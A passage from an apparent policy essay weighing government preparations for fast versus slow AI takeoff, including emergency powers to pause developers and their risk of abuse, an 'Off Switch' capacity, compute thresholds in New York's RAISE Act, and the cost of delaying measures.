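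| A limit on yearly capability growth | A fast takeoff | In a slow one, progress never reaches the limit |

The value of some of these responses depends on when the work starts. A vaccine factory that is half built when a fast takeoff begins could still be useful, and so could an agency that already has experienced staff. Most measures for a fast takeoff can sit unused at little expense. A government that prepares them has wasted some meetings and a few war games if takeoff is slow, whereas one that prepares only for a slow takeoff may have nothing ready if it is fast. On cost alone, the measures for a fast takeoff should therefore come first, although there is a case against this, which is mainly about power.

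### Emergency powers and their abuse

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to slow AI. A poorly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

This abuse would do more damage in a fast takeoff. If a government ordered one of two equal companies to pause for seven weeks, the other company's effective compute would grow almost fivefold during the pause in the software-driven scenario, but by about 17% in the strongly limited scenario. In a fast takeoff, the most useful emergency powers are therefore also the most tempting to misuse.

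Good design would reduce the risk. The same trigger could apply to every developer above a given level, so that officials could not choose whom to stop. An order could lapse after a few weeks unless a court or legislature renewed it, and the rules could require the government to publish its evidence. Graduated powers also help, since an official who can slow a single research project has less excuse for closing a whole company. These safeguards take time, though, and a review would be useless if it outlasted the emergency.

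MIRI argues in its agenda that even people who disagree about whether to halt AI should want the ability to do so. It calls the necessary equipment, laws and institutions an "Off Switch", and notes that they would also help against terrorism and international instability. This is a good argument for building the capacity in advance, because nobody can build monitoring equipment or train inspectors in the middle of a crisis. It doesn't settle who should control the switch. Under its preferred plan, MIRI rates the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low, but the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium. A switch that works remotely would also attract hackers and hostile governments.

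### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

Early rules can rely on a measure that later stops mattering. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. In the software-driven scenario, algorithms would become about 800 times as efficient in seven months. Training a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would then take about 10^23 operations. The largest developers would still be covered if they kept training bigger models, but newcomers could reach today's frontier while staying far below the threshold.

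According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois' audits check whether a developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly, even if the framework contained nothing useful about AI that does AI research.

This objection applies more to fixed thresholds than to preparation in general. Reports and embedded evaluators could show that a rule targeted the wrong thing, and regulators could then correct it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's oversight office can make its own rules and will recommend changes to the law in its annual reports. Yearly changes might be enough in the strongly limited scenario. In a fast takeoff, the office would need permission to update a threshold within days, which again raises the risk of abuse.

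### The temptation to wait

Evidence that hardware limits takeoff could encourage officials to relax. If they expect a six-year window, starting audits in 2028 and registering auditors in 2029 looks reasonable. They could also argue for waiting until they know which dangers are real, to avoid rules they would regret.

Waiting does the most harm in the middle scenario. If a measure takes a year to set up and a government starts when the window opens, the measure misses a seven-month window but is ready for the last nine months of a 21-month one. If the government first spends a year finding out how fast takeoff will be, the measure misses both windows. In a six-year window, the same delay cuts protection from five years to four.

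Even a year of supply-chain data might not be enough to answer the question. Companies' own records could settle it much sooner, which is a good reason to make reporting on how they use their chips one of the first measures. Meanwhile, officials could write and rehearse the orders they might need, and wait for the first reports before setting thresholds.
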